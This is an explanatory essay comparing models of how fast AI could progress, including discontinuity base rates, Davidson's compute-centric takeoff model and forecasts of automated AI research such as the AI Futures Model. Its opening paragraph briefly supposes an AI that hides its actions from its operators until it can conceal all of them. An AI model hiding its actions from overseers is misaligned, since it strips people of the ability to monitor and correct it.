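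I think this weakens the ape comparison considerably, but Yudkowsky has a fair reply. Evolution wasn't selecting people to build nuclear power stations either, yet brains it shaped for making hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build them. Some small changes in design must therefore bring many abilities at once. He also argues that an AI with 95% of the right components would have less than 10% of the effect. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them. The main question is whether AI developers will find a design that brings many abilities at once before weaker designs have changed the economy.

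### How often technologies have jumped

Other technologies offer some evidence on how common jumps are. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues measure a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention raises it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. A jump is *large* if it contains at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and *robust* if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

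AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 39 large jumps, of which 14 were robust. Ten events produced those 14, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one. The jumps include nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The two AI cases were the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012. Neither contained a jump of even ten years, though the researchers had only two years of earlier data to compare AlexNet with. The paper mentions 48 further events that broke a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for these to be clearly remarkable.

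The figure of 12 out of 38, or 32%, is at best a loose upper bound, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds a large, robust jump in about 4 of a separate set of 50 technologies, or 8%, which its author thinks may still be too high. These figures also cover long histories. The trends in the AI Impacts study averaged about one such jump per thousand years, which would be roughly a 1% chance per decade.

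Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. This fits Christiano's argument about what people directly optimise, although six trends is a very small sample.

This study measures leaps in years of progress and requires ten years for even a moderate discontinuity. If AI software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a thousandfold leap overnight would equal less than four years of progress and would not count. The base rate is therefore of little use for estimating the chance of leaps that would be small by historical standards but enormous in practice.

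The study's evidence also comes from technologies that didn't improve themselves. Yudkowsky thinks base rates work well when a new case resembles the old ones, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. People disagree about which old cases resemble AI. Hanson looks to farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil looks to Moore's law. That is a reasonable objection to treating 1% or 32% as the probability of a jump in AI. Still, the study suggests that large jumps are uncommon, so anyone who predicts one needs a specific reason.

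### What recent models have changed

Recent AI progress fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Developers have made language models more capable largely by training bigger ones with more data and computing power, and average performance has risen fairly smoothly. Weaker models were useful enough to sell, and programmers at AI companies already use them in their work. In 2013 Yudkowsky considered it pointless to predict AI by adding up computing power and expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, though he allowed that much more hardware might push an existing design past the threshold. He has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had argued to Hanson would suggest.

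This counts against one version of the jump, in which a single insight turns a small project's nearly useless program into general AI. A later jump is harder to rule out. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that systems such as GPT-3 had wide but shallow generality, because they learn huge numbers of simple patterns in training. Developers might still find a deeper kind that carries over to many new tasks at once. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to limit weaker AI's effect on the economy, so world output could stay on trend until an AI is capable enough to get around those obstacles.

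Smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against this later jump, since Yudkowsky's view also allows for smooth progress beforehand. Christiano offered to bet with him on any question about AI, science or technology, and the two spent a good deal of time looking for events before any such jump on which their predictions differed.

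## The view that automation spreads task by task over several years

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks, whereas the debate over a sudden jump mostly treats intelligence as a single quantity that rises either gradually or suddenly. Machines take over some tasks, people move to the ones that remain, and the economy changes long before machines can do everything. Davidson (2023) bases a calculation on this idea in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He estimates how much harder it is to train AGI than to train an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, then simulates how quickly companies and their AI systems would get from that AI to AGI.

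The *Takeoff speeds report* borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape and the abilities of computers as a rising tide. The water reaches low ground such as arithmetic early, while art and science stand much higher. In the report's version, each task is a piece of land whose area is proportional to what people earned for that task in 2020. Takeoff is the time the water takes to rise from covering 20% of the land to all of it.

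### The distance from 20% to 100%

Davidson measures the water level in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The effective compute of a training run depends on how much money a company spends on it, how many arithmetic operations each dollar buys, and how efficient the algorithms are. Doubling any one of these doubles the effective compute.

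He assumes that some amount of computing would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, if experts had been given a few years to experiment with it. His central estimate is 10³⁶ operations, which he adapts from an earlier report by Cotra that compares AI training with human brains and evolution. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10²⁴. In this framework, better algorithms only reduce the computing that AGI requires. The framework therefore excludes, by assumption, one of the main arguments for a jump, which is that AGI may need a new idea without which no amount of computing would work.

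The *effective FLOP gap* is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can readily do 100% of tasks, divided by the amount needed to train one that can do 20%. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess is 10,000, which puts the 20% level at 10³² effective FLOP. He considers anything from about 10 to 10⁸ plausible.

The evidence for this number is thin and inconsistent. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed, partly from playing with both, that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which implies a gap of roughly 100,000 times as much computing. Comparisons of human brains suggest a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If that pattern continued, a brain ten times as large would go with about 120 extra points, and a model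 ten times as large might take 100 times as much computing to train.

The gap may also be small because it is hard to automate only part of a job. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms normally take decades to rearrange work around a new machine. An AI that can usefully take over a fifth of a job with little rearrangement may therefore be close to being able to do all of it. On the other hand, AI might learn 20% of tasks from exercises that last a few seconds but need exercises that last months for the rest, in which case the gap would exceed 100,000.

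### How automated tasks produce more automation

Once the model has a link between effective compute and tasks, it repeats the same steps over and over:

1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do.
2. It checks whether there is enough computing power to run the necessary copies. If there is, AI takes over those tasks and people move to the others.
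3. Output rises in the general economy, in chip research and in software research.
4. A richer economy spends more on training, chips do more per dollar, and software improves. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, and AI can do more tasks.

If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and do twice as much of each. If AI also doubles the output of its own half, total output doubles. AI could soon do far more than that, but the tasks that people still do would limit total output. On Davidson's best guess about the strength of this limit, even unlimited AI adds only another factor of four, for a total of eight. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That is 1.25 to 2 times for 20% of tasks, and 4 to 64 times for 75%.

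The same formula applies to research, so AI's contribution to its own progress is modest at first and very large near the end. In the model, computing power for experiments limits software research, much as machinery limits the production of goods.

Investors also speed up progress in Davidson's model. He assumes that they "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Worldwide spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and the largest training run's share of those chips triples each year until it reaches a cap. Companies also increase their research staff. To estimate how much progress this research produces, he fits equations like Jones's to historical data. On these estimates, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research produces about five doublings in the computing a dollar buys. The corresponding figure for software is 1.25.

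### The three-year result

Davidson builds up to his main result in stages, and the table shows how much each one matters.

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple extrapolation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more of the obstacles | 12 years |
| AI also automates research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

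The eight-year figure assumes that companies demonstrate their AI systems but nobody uses them for work. Giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips narrows the gap by a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 1,000 takes most of the eight years, at about 2.5-fold growth a year. Automation later shortens the slower 12-year version by a factor of about 2.5.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the 10,000 runs and a version of the model that lets readers enter their own values. The median run is faster than Davidson's best guess partly because he excluded combinations of inputs under which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Excluding them lowered the median gap to about 2,000. The runs also allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. If it is, AI is already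 speeding up its own development considerably by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

Among the runs that reach full automation by 2100, takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson's own estimate is wider, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He raised the probability of very short takeoffs because the model can't represent most kinds of sudden jump. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall because the model leaves out delays in gathering data, putting AI to use and moving staff to new work.

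Takeoff in this model is gradual in that it has no sudden jumps, but it accelerates sharply. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time for software is 2.4 years. Two years before, it is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is about ten weeks. The doubling time of world output falls from 8.4 years to about eight months over the same period, although Davidson thinks this is too fast, because firms in the model can use every new AI immediately.

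In practice, he expects AI use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI does what people intend. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his reasons. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and firms threatened by AI will try to block it, and people will be slow to let machines make important decisions. He expects fewer such obstacles inside AI companies.

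### Inputs that have aged

The most outdated input is the pace of software progress. Davidson assumed software would take 2.5 years to double. This was cautious even in 2023, since most measurements he cited gave one to two years. Chan and colleagues' more recent figure is 4.5 months.

Over six years, software that doubles every 2.5 years improves about fivefold, while software that doubles every 4.5 months improves about 65,000-fold. The second improvement is about 12,000 times the first, a difference larger than Davidson's whole effective FLOP gap. At the faster rate, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would be equivalent to one of 6.5 × 10³¹ operations using 2020 algorithms, close to the level at which his model has AI doing 20% of all tasks. Nobody knows whether software has improved this fast since 2020, and efficiency gains in predicting text may not carry over to every task. But if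 software has improved this fast and the gains do carry over, either AI can already do close to 20% of all tasks or Davidson set that threshold too low.

Davidson's assumptions about investment are also dated. When he wrote, companies spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI software and hardware, and his simulated investors waited for AI that could do 6% of tasks before ramping up spending. Annual spending has since reached hundreds of billions of dollars. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also notes that AI companies report using AI to speed up their research. In 2023, Davidson rejected some combinations of inputs because they implied that AI was already doing too much research. Some of those combinations might therefore look realistic today.

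He was more accurate in arguing that companies could make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished AI work on each problem for longer. At the time, OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off in his forecasting model makes full automation arrive about five years earlier. Models that reason at length before they answer have since become standard.

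### Can tasks be put in order?

The rising tide analogy treats AI capability as a single level. Each task requires a certain amount of effective compute, and AI can do every task whose requirement has been met. Real AI systems are more uneven, with huge advantages over people at some tasks and few at others. They can memorise enormous amounts of text and never get tired, but they learn more easily where data are plentiful and answers are simple to check.

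Davidson acknowledges that AI's strengths are uneven, and this is one of his reasons for allowing for a slow takeoff. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, using methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest. AI might likewise automate 20% of today's tasks without getting close to the others. He also points out that the evidence from brains and IQ, which suggests a small gap, treats intelligence as one-dimensional and so ignores this unevenness. Tasks can still be ranked by how hard they are for AI, even if its strengths are uneven. The difficulty is that the ranking and the distances between tasks might change with the training method, and the model assumes they don't.

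The code that sets these distances causes a more specific problem. It calculates the level for every share of tasks from just two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the gap between 20% and 100%. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computing than Davidson thought, but doesn't change their mind about the 20% level. The gap then grows from 10⁴ to 10⁷, with these results:

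| Share of tasks | Effective compute, original | Effective compute, harder final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

In this scenario, the easiest tasks take less computing to automate, although the tasks themselves have not changed. The 5% level takes about a twelfth of the computing it did before, so investors "wake up" about two and a half years sooner, and the extra money speeds up everything that follows. Takeoff lasts about 8.6 years. It lasts 11 years with different code that leaves the levels below 20% where they were and also spaces the later ones differently.

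Davidson replies that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably also lie close together below it. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but it doesn't apply if the reason for expecting a large gap concerns only the hardest tasks, such as a need for a costly kind of training that other tasks don't require. The original code also conflicts with his expectations. It puts the first tasks only a factor of 100 below the 20% level, while he expects the gap from 1% to 20% to be at least as wide as the gap from 20% to 100%.

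Another objection is that whatever makes takeoff slow may affect several of the model's inputs at once. In the model, if the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because weaker AI starts helping with research earlier. Davidson presents this as a lesson about the real world, but it depends on changing only the gap. If AI has trouble with the later tasks because they are hard to fit into existing work, the tasks it can do are probably also poor substitutes for the ones it can't, and firms may not want to pay for long thinking times. When all three inputs change together, AGI arrives later even though its training requirement stays the same.

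Davidson also claims that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He argues that AI already improves quickly and will probably improve faster once it can do 20% of tasks, so if ten years at that pace isn't enough, the remaining tasks must be very hard. This argument works well if difficulty means computing power, but less well if the later tasks need data that companies can collect only slowly. Investors could then lose interest after the easy successes, and takeoff could take a long time even though the computing requirement is modest. Davidson lists the model's omission of data as a limitation, but the 10,000 runs vary only the model's inputs, not its structure, so their range doesn't include this kind of uncertainty.

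Automation may also create new tasks, as it has in the past. The model ends when AI can do everything people did in 2020, but people may be doing other kinds of work by then. Davidson suggests including the new tasks in the requirement for AGI and assuming that the remaining human tasks hold output back more. But a longer takeoff gives people more time to invent new kinds of work, so the user would have to guess how long takeoff lasts, which the model is meant to calculate, before setting the requirement.

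None of this gives much reason to expect a sudden jump instead, but it does make the three-year figure more an illustration than a measurement. The feedback from partial automation is more reliable than that figure, because it would operate under many different orderings of tasks.

### Investment as a choice, and research as a network

Davidson admits that his investment rules are crude, since spending simply changes pace at the 6% mark. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) keeps the link from effective compute to automated tasks but replaces these rules. Its investors look ahead and weigh spending on AI against consumption today, and building up quickly costs them extra. With the standard settings, they initially invest far more in AI than real companies did in 2025, because the future gains from automation are so large. Growth also accelerates well before AI can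 do everything. The investment gap could mean that companies are spending too little, but it could equally mean that real investors are less certain about AI than the simulated ones, who know in advance that automation will pay.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of when feedback of this kind makes growth accelerate at all. They model the economy as an *innovation network* of several research sectors, rather than the single stock of ideas in the simple version of Jones's equation. Each sector gets harder to advance as it progresses, but progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more AI assistants, which may in turn help design chips.

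This is *technological feedback*. In *economic feedback*, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single sector meets that condition alone.

Suppose, as a simplification, that AI does all software research and the returns to research effort, r, are 0.8. If AI labour rises by 1%, software eventually improves by 0.8%, so companies can run 0.8% more AI researchers on the same chips. Each round's gain is smaller than the last, so progress slows down.

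Suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, where Davidson (2023) estimates returns of about 5. An extra 1% of AI labour then raises total effort in chip research by about 0.05%, and chips improve by 5 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Together, better software and better chips increase the number of AI researchers by 1.05%, which is more than the original 1%, so growth accelerates. If AI also does 5% of the work in the rest of the economy, output rises by about 0.05%. Companies that spend a constant share of output on computing can then buy 0.05% more computing, which brings the total increase in AI researchers to 1.10%.

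The paper's own simulation, which is calibrated to trends in AI progress, has a similar structure. Complete automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. The six years don't include the time needed to automate software research completely. The finding that so little automation outside software can be enough is more useful than the six-year figure.

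The 5% figure is a stronger assumption than it looks, though. The example above works only if additional AI labour keeps raising chip research at the same rate, however much AI labour there already is. But if AI does only 5% of the tasks and people do the other 95%, the human tasks will eventually limit progress, and adding more AI will achieve almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Much of the disagreement is then about how fast AI learns new tasks, which people who expect slow progress also dispute.

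No one yet has a reliable estimate of how strong these combined feedbacks are. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed measuring their condition for acceleration with economic feedback included as future work, along with extending their model to include separate sectors for software, hardware and data. They also want to measure the returns to research when growth isn't steady.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do new kinds of work. This distinction gives a reason for Chan and colleagues' doubt that many mediocre researchers could replace one genius. If some research tasks are beyond a given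 AI, running more copies won't help, and acceleration will depend on how soon new models can do those tasks.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson's 2023 model combined all its feedback loops. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three loops and think each could drive accelerating progress by itself.

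| Loop | What AI improves | What delays the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms that run on existing chips | Experiments, training and testing |
| Chip technology | The computing that each dollar buys | New designs, changes to factories and the replacement of old chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips made each year | Construction of factories, machinery and power plants |

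How soon a feedback loop reaches infinity depends on its initial doubling time as well as its returns. Davidson's 2023 estimates put returns at 1.25 for software and about 5 for chip technology, so chips exceed the threshold of 1 by much more. If λ is 1, each doubling of software takes 87% as long as the previous one, while each doubling of chip technology takes 57% as long. Starting from his doubling times of 2.5 years for software and 3 years for chips, software would reach infinity after about 19 years and chips after about 7. But if software started by doubling every 4.5 months, with the same returns of 1.25, it would reach infinity in under three years.

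This comparison overstates the effect of improving chips because the equation leaves out delays. A better algorithm can run on existing chips, but a better chip design has no effect until a factory makes it. The AI workforce then grows only as companies install the new chips.

Chip production differs from the other loops because it doesn't require new ideas. If AI and robots could do all the work of building chip factories, including making the machines and the robots, then twice as many of them could build twice as many factories. That gives exponential growth at a constant rate. For the growth rate to rise, larger factories have to be more efficient, or the methods of building them have to improve. Expanding chip production also requires capable robots, while software research needs only computers.

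The loops would probably also start at different times. AI companies can use a new model in their own software research almost immediately, but changing how chip factories work takes longer, and building new ones takes years. If software progress could not keep accelerating on its own, the slower loops could still produce acceleration later, with more warning because much of the work would be visible construction.

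## The view that automated AI research makes software progress accelerate

If AI systems did all the research on AI software, each improvement could be used immediately to develop the next, and progress might accelerate without any new hardware. Eth and Davidson make this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and call the result a *software intelligence explosion*. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including the model's structure, the training method, the data and the programs that let a model use tools.

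### From more researchers to faster doublings

The argument begins with the size of the workforce. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that number was probably hundreds of thousands and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software, but most of them don't work on the leading systems.

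The first AI that can do all of this research may need a lot of computing power to run. If it takes thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the AI to become more efficient quickly, because they estimate that software efficiency already doubles about every six months. They suggest it might double every month or two with the extra researchers.

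Later improvements are harder to find, so this faster pace might not last. The outcome depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the last, as in the earlier example of machines that design their successors. In Eth and Davidson's version, the first doubling of efficiency takes two months. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. If each takes three times as much, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

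The dividing line is r = 1, which corresponds to a doubling of the required work. From past research, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is roughly between 1 and 4, then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers also had more computing power every year. They conclude that an explosion is fairly likely but far from certain. The computing power needed for experiments or the months needed to train new models could slow or prevent it.

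If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in the slower case, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to a year of today's progress from software and chips combined. A company that stopped buying chips at full automation could therefore still see a year of rapid progress, starting with AI that was already very capable.

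Physical limits must eventually end any acceleration, but Eth and Davidson see little reason to expect those limits just above human ability, since humans are probably the first species clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. They also think steady exponential growth is unlikely, because r would have to stay at exactly 1. That might happen if people kept slowing research when progress alarmed them and relaxing the rules when it disappointed them, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

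### A simulation with three main inputs

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate such an explosion, starting when AI takes over all AI research. The simulation holds computing power fixed and assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. Three inputs determine most of the result.

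| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

"Full automation" needs an exact definition, because replacing each researcher with one equally good AI would change very little. Davidson and Houlden suppose that each researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, but progress speeds up by less than that because the computing power for experiments stays the same.

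Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up in several ways. In a survey, five AI researchers thought this kind of automation would speed up overall AI progress about fivefold on average, with answers from 2 to 20. If software has been responsible for half of recent progress, that means a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated the separate gains, such as those from fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 28-fold. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, since weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

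They start from an estimate of 1.4 for r in image recognition. They raise it to about 4 because better software also makes AI more capable, then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the simulation holds hardware fixed and because improvements get harder to find as software approaches its limit. The range is from a third of this value to three times it, which gives about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates.

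The room for improvement in training efficiency is the least certain input. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching human learning would make training 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the possible gain at between 100 and a million times.

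Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than humans a machine could learn. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, but by their rough count it takes in only a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than would be ideal for training a language model of that size. More data might therefore bring a 10- to 100,000-fold gain. Better-chosen lessons, better learning algorithms and faster communication between copies of an AI might each bring further gains. Multiplying the highest estimates gives 10¹⁴, which they reduce to 10¹⁰ because it seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap.

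In total, software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so these gains would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They admit that the gains would far exceed anything on record and that much of the calculation is guesswork.

### What the simulation produces

Each doubling of software in the simulation takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The exponent p measures how strongly the pace responds to more AI labour, and its median is only 0.3 because computing power for experiments limits what extra researchers can do. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. The simulation lowers r by the same amount at each doubling, so it reaches zero at the limit. With all inputs at their medians, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so progress accelerates only modestly after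 the initial jump and then slows.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different inputs. The table shows how often software improvements alone compressed several years of AI progress into a shorter period.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% of runs | 41% of runs |
| At least 10 years | 18% of runs | 12% of runs |

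These are years of total AI progress, half of which has come from chips. Making three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The assumed range for the initial speed-up already gives a 60% chance that software improves at least that fast, so the 57% figure would hardly change if progress never accelerated after the initial jump. The figure reflects the assumed size of that jump more than it supports an explosion.

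Acceleration matters more for the extreme results. Compressing three years of progress into four months requires an average 18-fold speed-up. The initial speed-up is that large only 21% of the time, but 41% of runs achieve the compression.

In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, though Davidson and Houlden also use a higher r and allow more room for improvement because this version starts earlier. Needing to train each new model from scratch barely changes the results. They conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as today and might be ten times as fast. They think making it 30 times as fast would take a fundamentally new approach to AI.

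### Dividing human research time by a multiplier

A single software level can't show which skills AI must gain. In *Takeoff Forecast*, written to support the detailed AI scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split the path to superintelligence into steps between milestones. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI assistance or more chips. They then divided this time by a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster software improves with AI assistance than without it.

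| Step | Human-only research | Multiplier, start to end | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

A *superhuman coder* does the programming in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best human programmer. The company can also run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers, using 5% of the company's computing power. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

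Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take four years of human research. With a constant multiplier of 5, that work would take 9.6 months, and with a multiplier of 25 it would take 1.9 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds. The first year's worth of research then takes 2.0 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6, for a total of 4.8 months, or 0.4 years. They also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which helps to bring their median down to 0.3 years.

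The four-year estimate combines several possibilities. If AI only lacks the right training exercises, human researchers might need two years to supply them. If those exercises take much more computing power, or if AI needs a scientific breakthrough, the researchers might need about five years.

The multipliers are also largely guesswork. A superhuman coder might speed up the writing of code about 100-fold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated the gains from wasting less computing power, running smaller experiments and concentrating on the best project, and settled on a multiplier of 5. For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave 417, which they thought was too high. Two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

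Davidson and Houlden also used one of those surveys, the survey of five researchers, and took some of their estimates of the initial speed-up from *AI 2027*. The two forecasts are therefore not independent, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

In total, this method estimates that AI would do more than a century of human research in about a year. The estimate is very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% range for human-only research is 2.4 to a million years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give about a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100 even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

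### Why the method changed

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The largest error they found was in their companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. They had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so in Jones's equation a single doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. A programming error had also exaggerated the help from AI systems weaker than the superhuman coder.

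Correcting these problems moved the forecast for the superhuman coder about two years later. Accounting for computing power for experiments, which the old method had left out, added another year. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added a year, and so did revised estimates of other inputs. With every input at its median, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Lifland's personal forecast was already 2030, because he expected the old method to contain mistakes.

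The old takeoff calculation also relied heavily on one guess, Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of the time from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. They worked out r from that estimate and used the same r for the later steps. They later replaced this with an estimate of how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments.

### Research taste

*Research taste* is the skill of setting a good direction, choosing informative experiments and learning the right lessons from them. It matters because faster programming stops helping much once experiments occupy all the chips. If a company can run 100 experiments a month and its researchers learn to choose experiments twice as valuable, it makes twice as much progress with the same chips.

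The evidence that research taste varies widely is weak but suggestive. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and differences in taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that AI could go far beyond the best researchers, since ability doesn't seem to level off among them.

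The AI Futures Model has three stages. The first ends at the Automated Coder and the second at the Superhuman AI Researcher. The third continues to the limits of intelligence, passing the other milestones in the table.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research and has research taste as good as the best human researcher's |
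| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest of these to AGI, though its standard is higher than AGI's. The AI Futures Project calculates it only very roughly, because its model mainly tracks how good AI is at AI research.

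**Automating coding.** The forecast starts from METR's measurements of AI systems' *time horizons*. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend the trend to that level. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's help with research.

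They also assume that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Kokotajlo admits that this argument depends on how one interprets time horizons. If the trend is exponential instead and his other inputs stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives five years later.

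**Automating research taste.** Once AI does all the coding, people still choose the experiments. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste in choosing them is at the start, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research when computing power for experiments is limited.

**Reaching superintelligence.** AI now does all the research, so better research taste can help it improve its taste further. This can make progress accelerate without more chips or better coding, but only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last, and doublings speed up at least that much in 17% of simulations.

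The result is surprisingly modest for a group that many people associate with fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast taste would grow from how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other measures, but taste might improve at a different speed. In the simulations, companies also keep buying chips, so AI can still reach superintelligence when taste alone isn't enough.

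### Forecasts that keep moving

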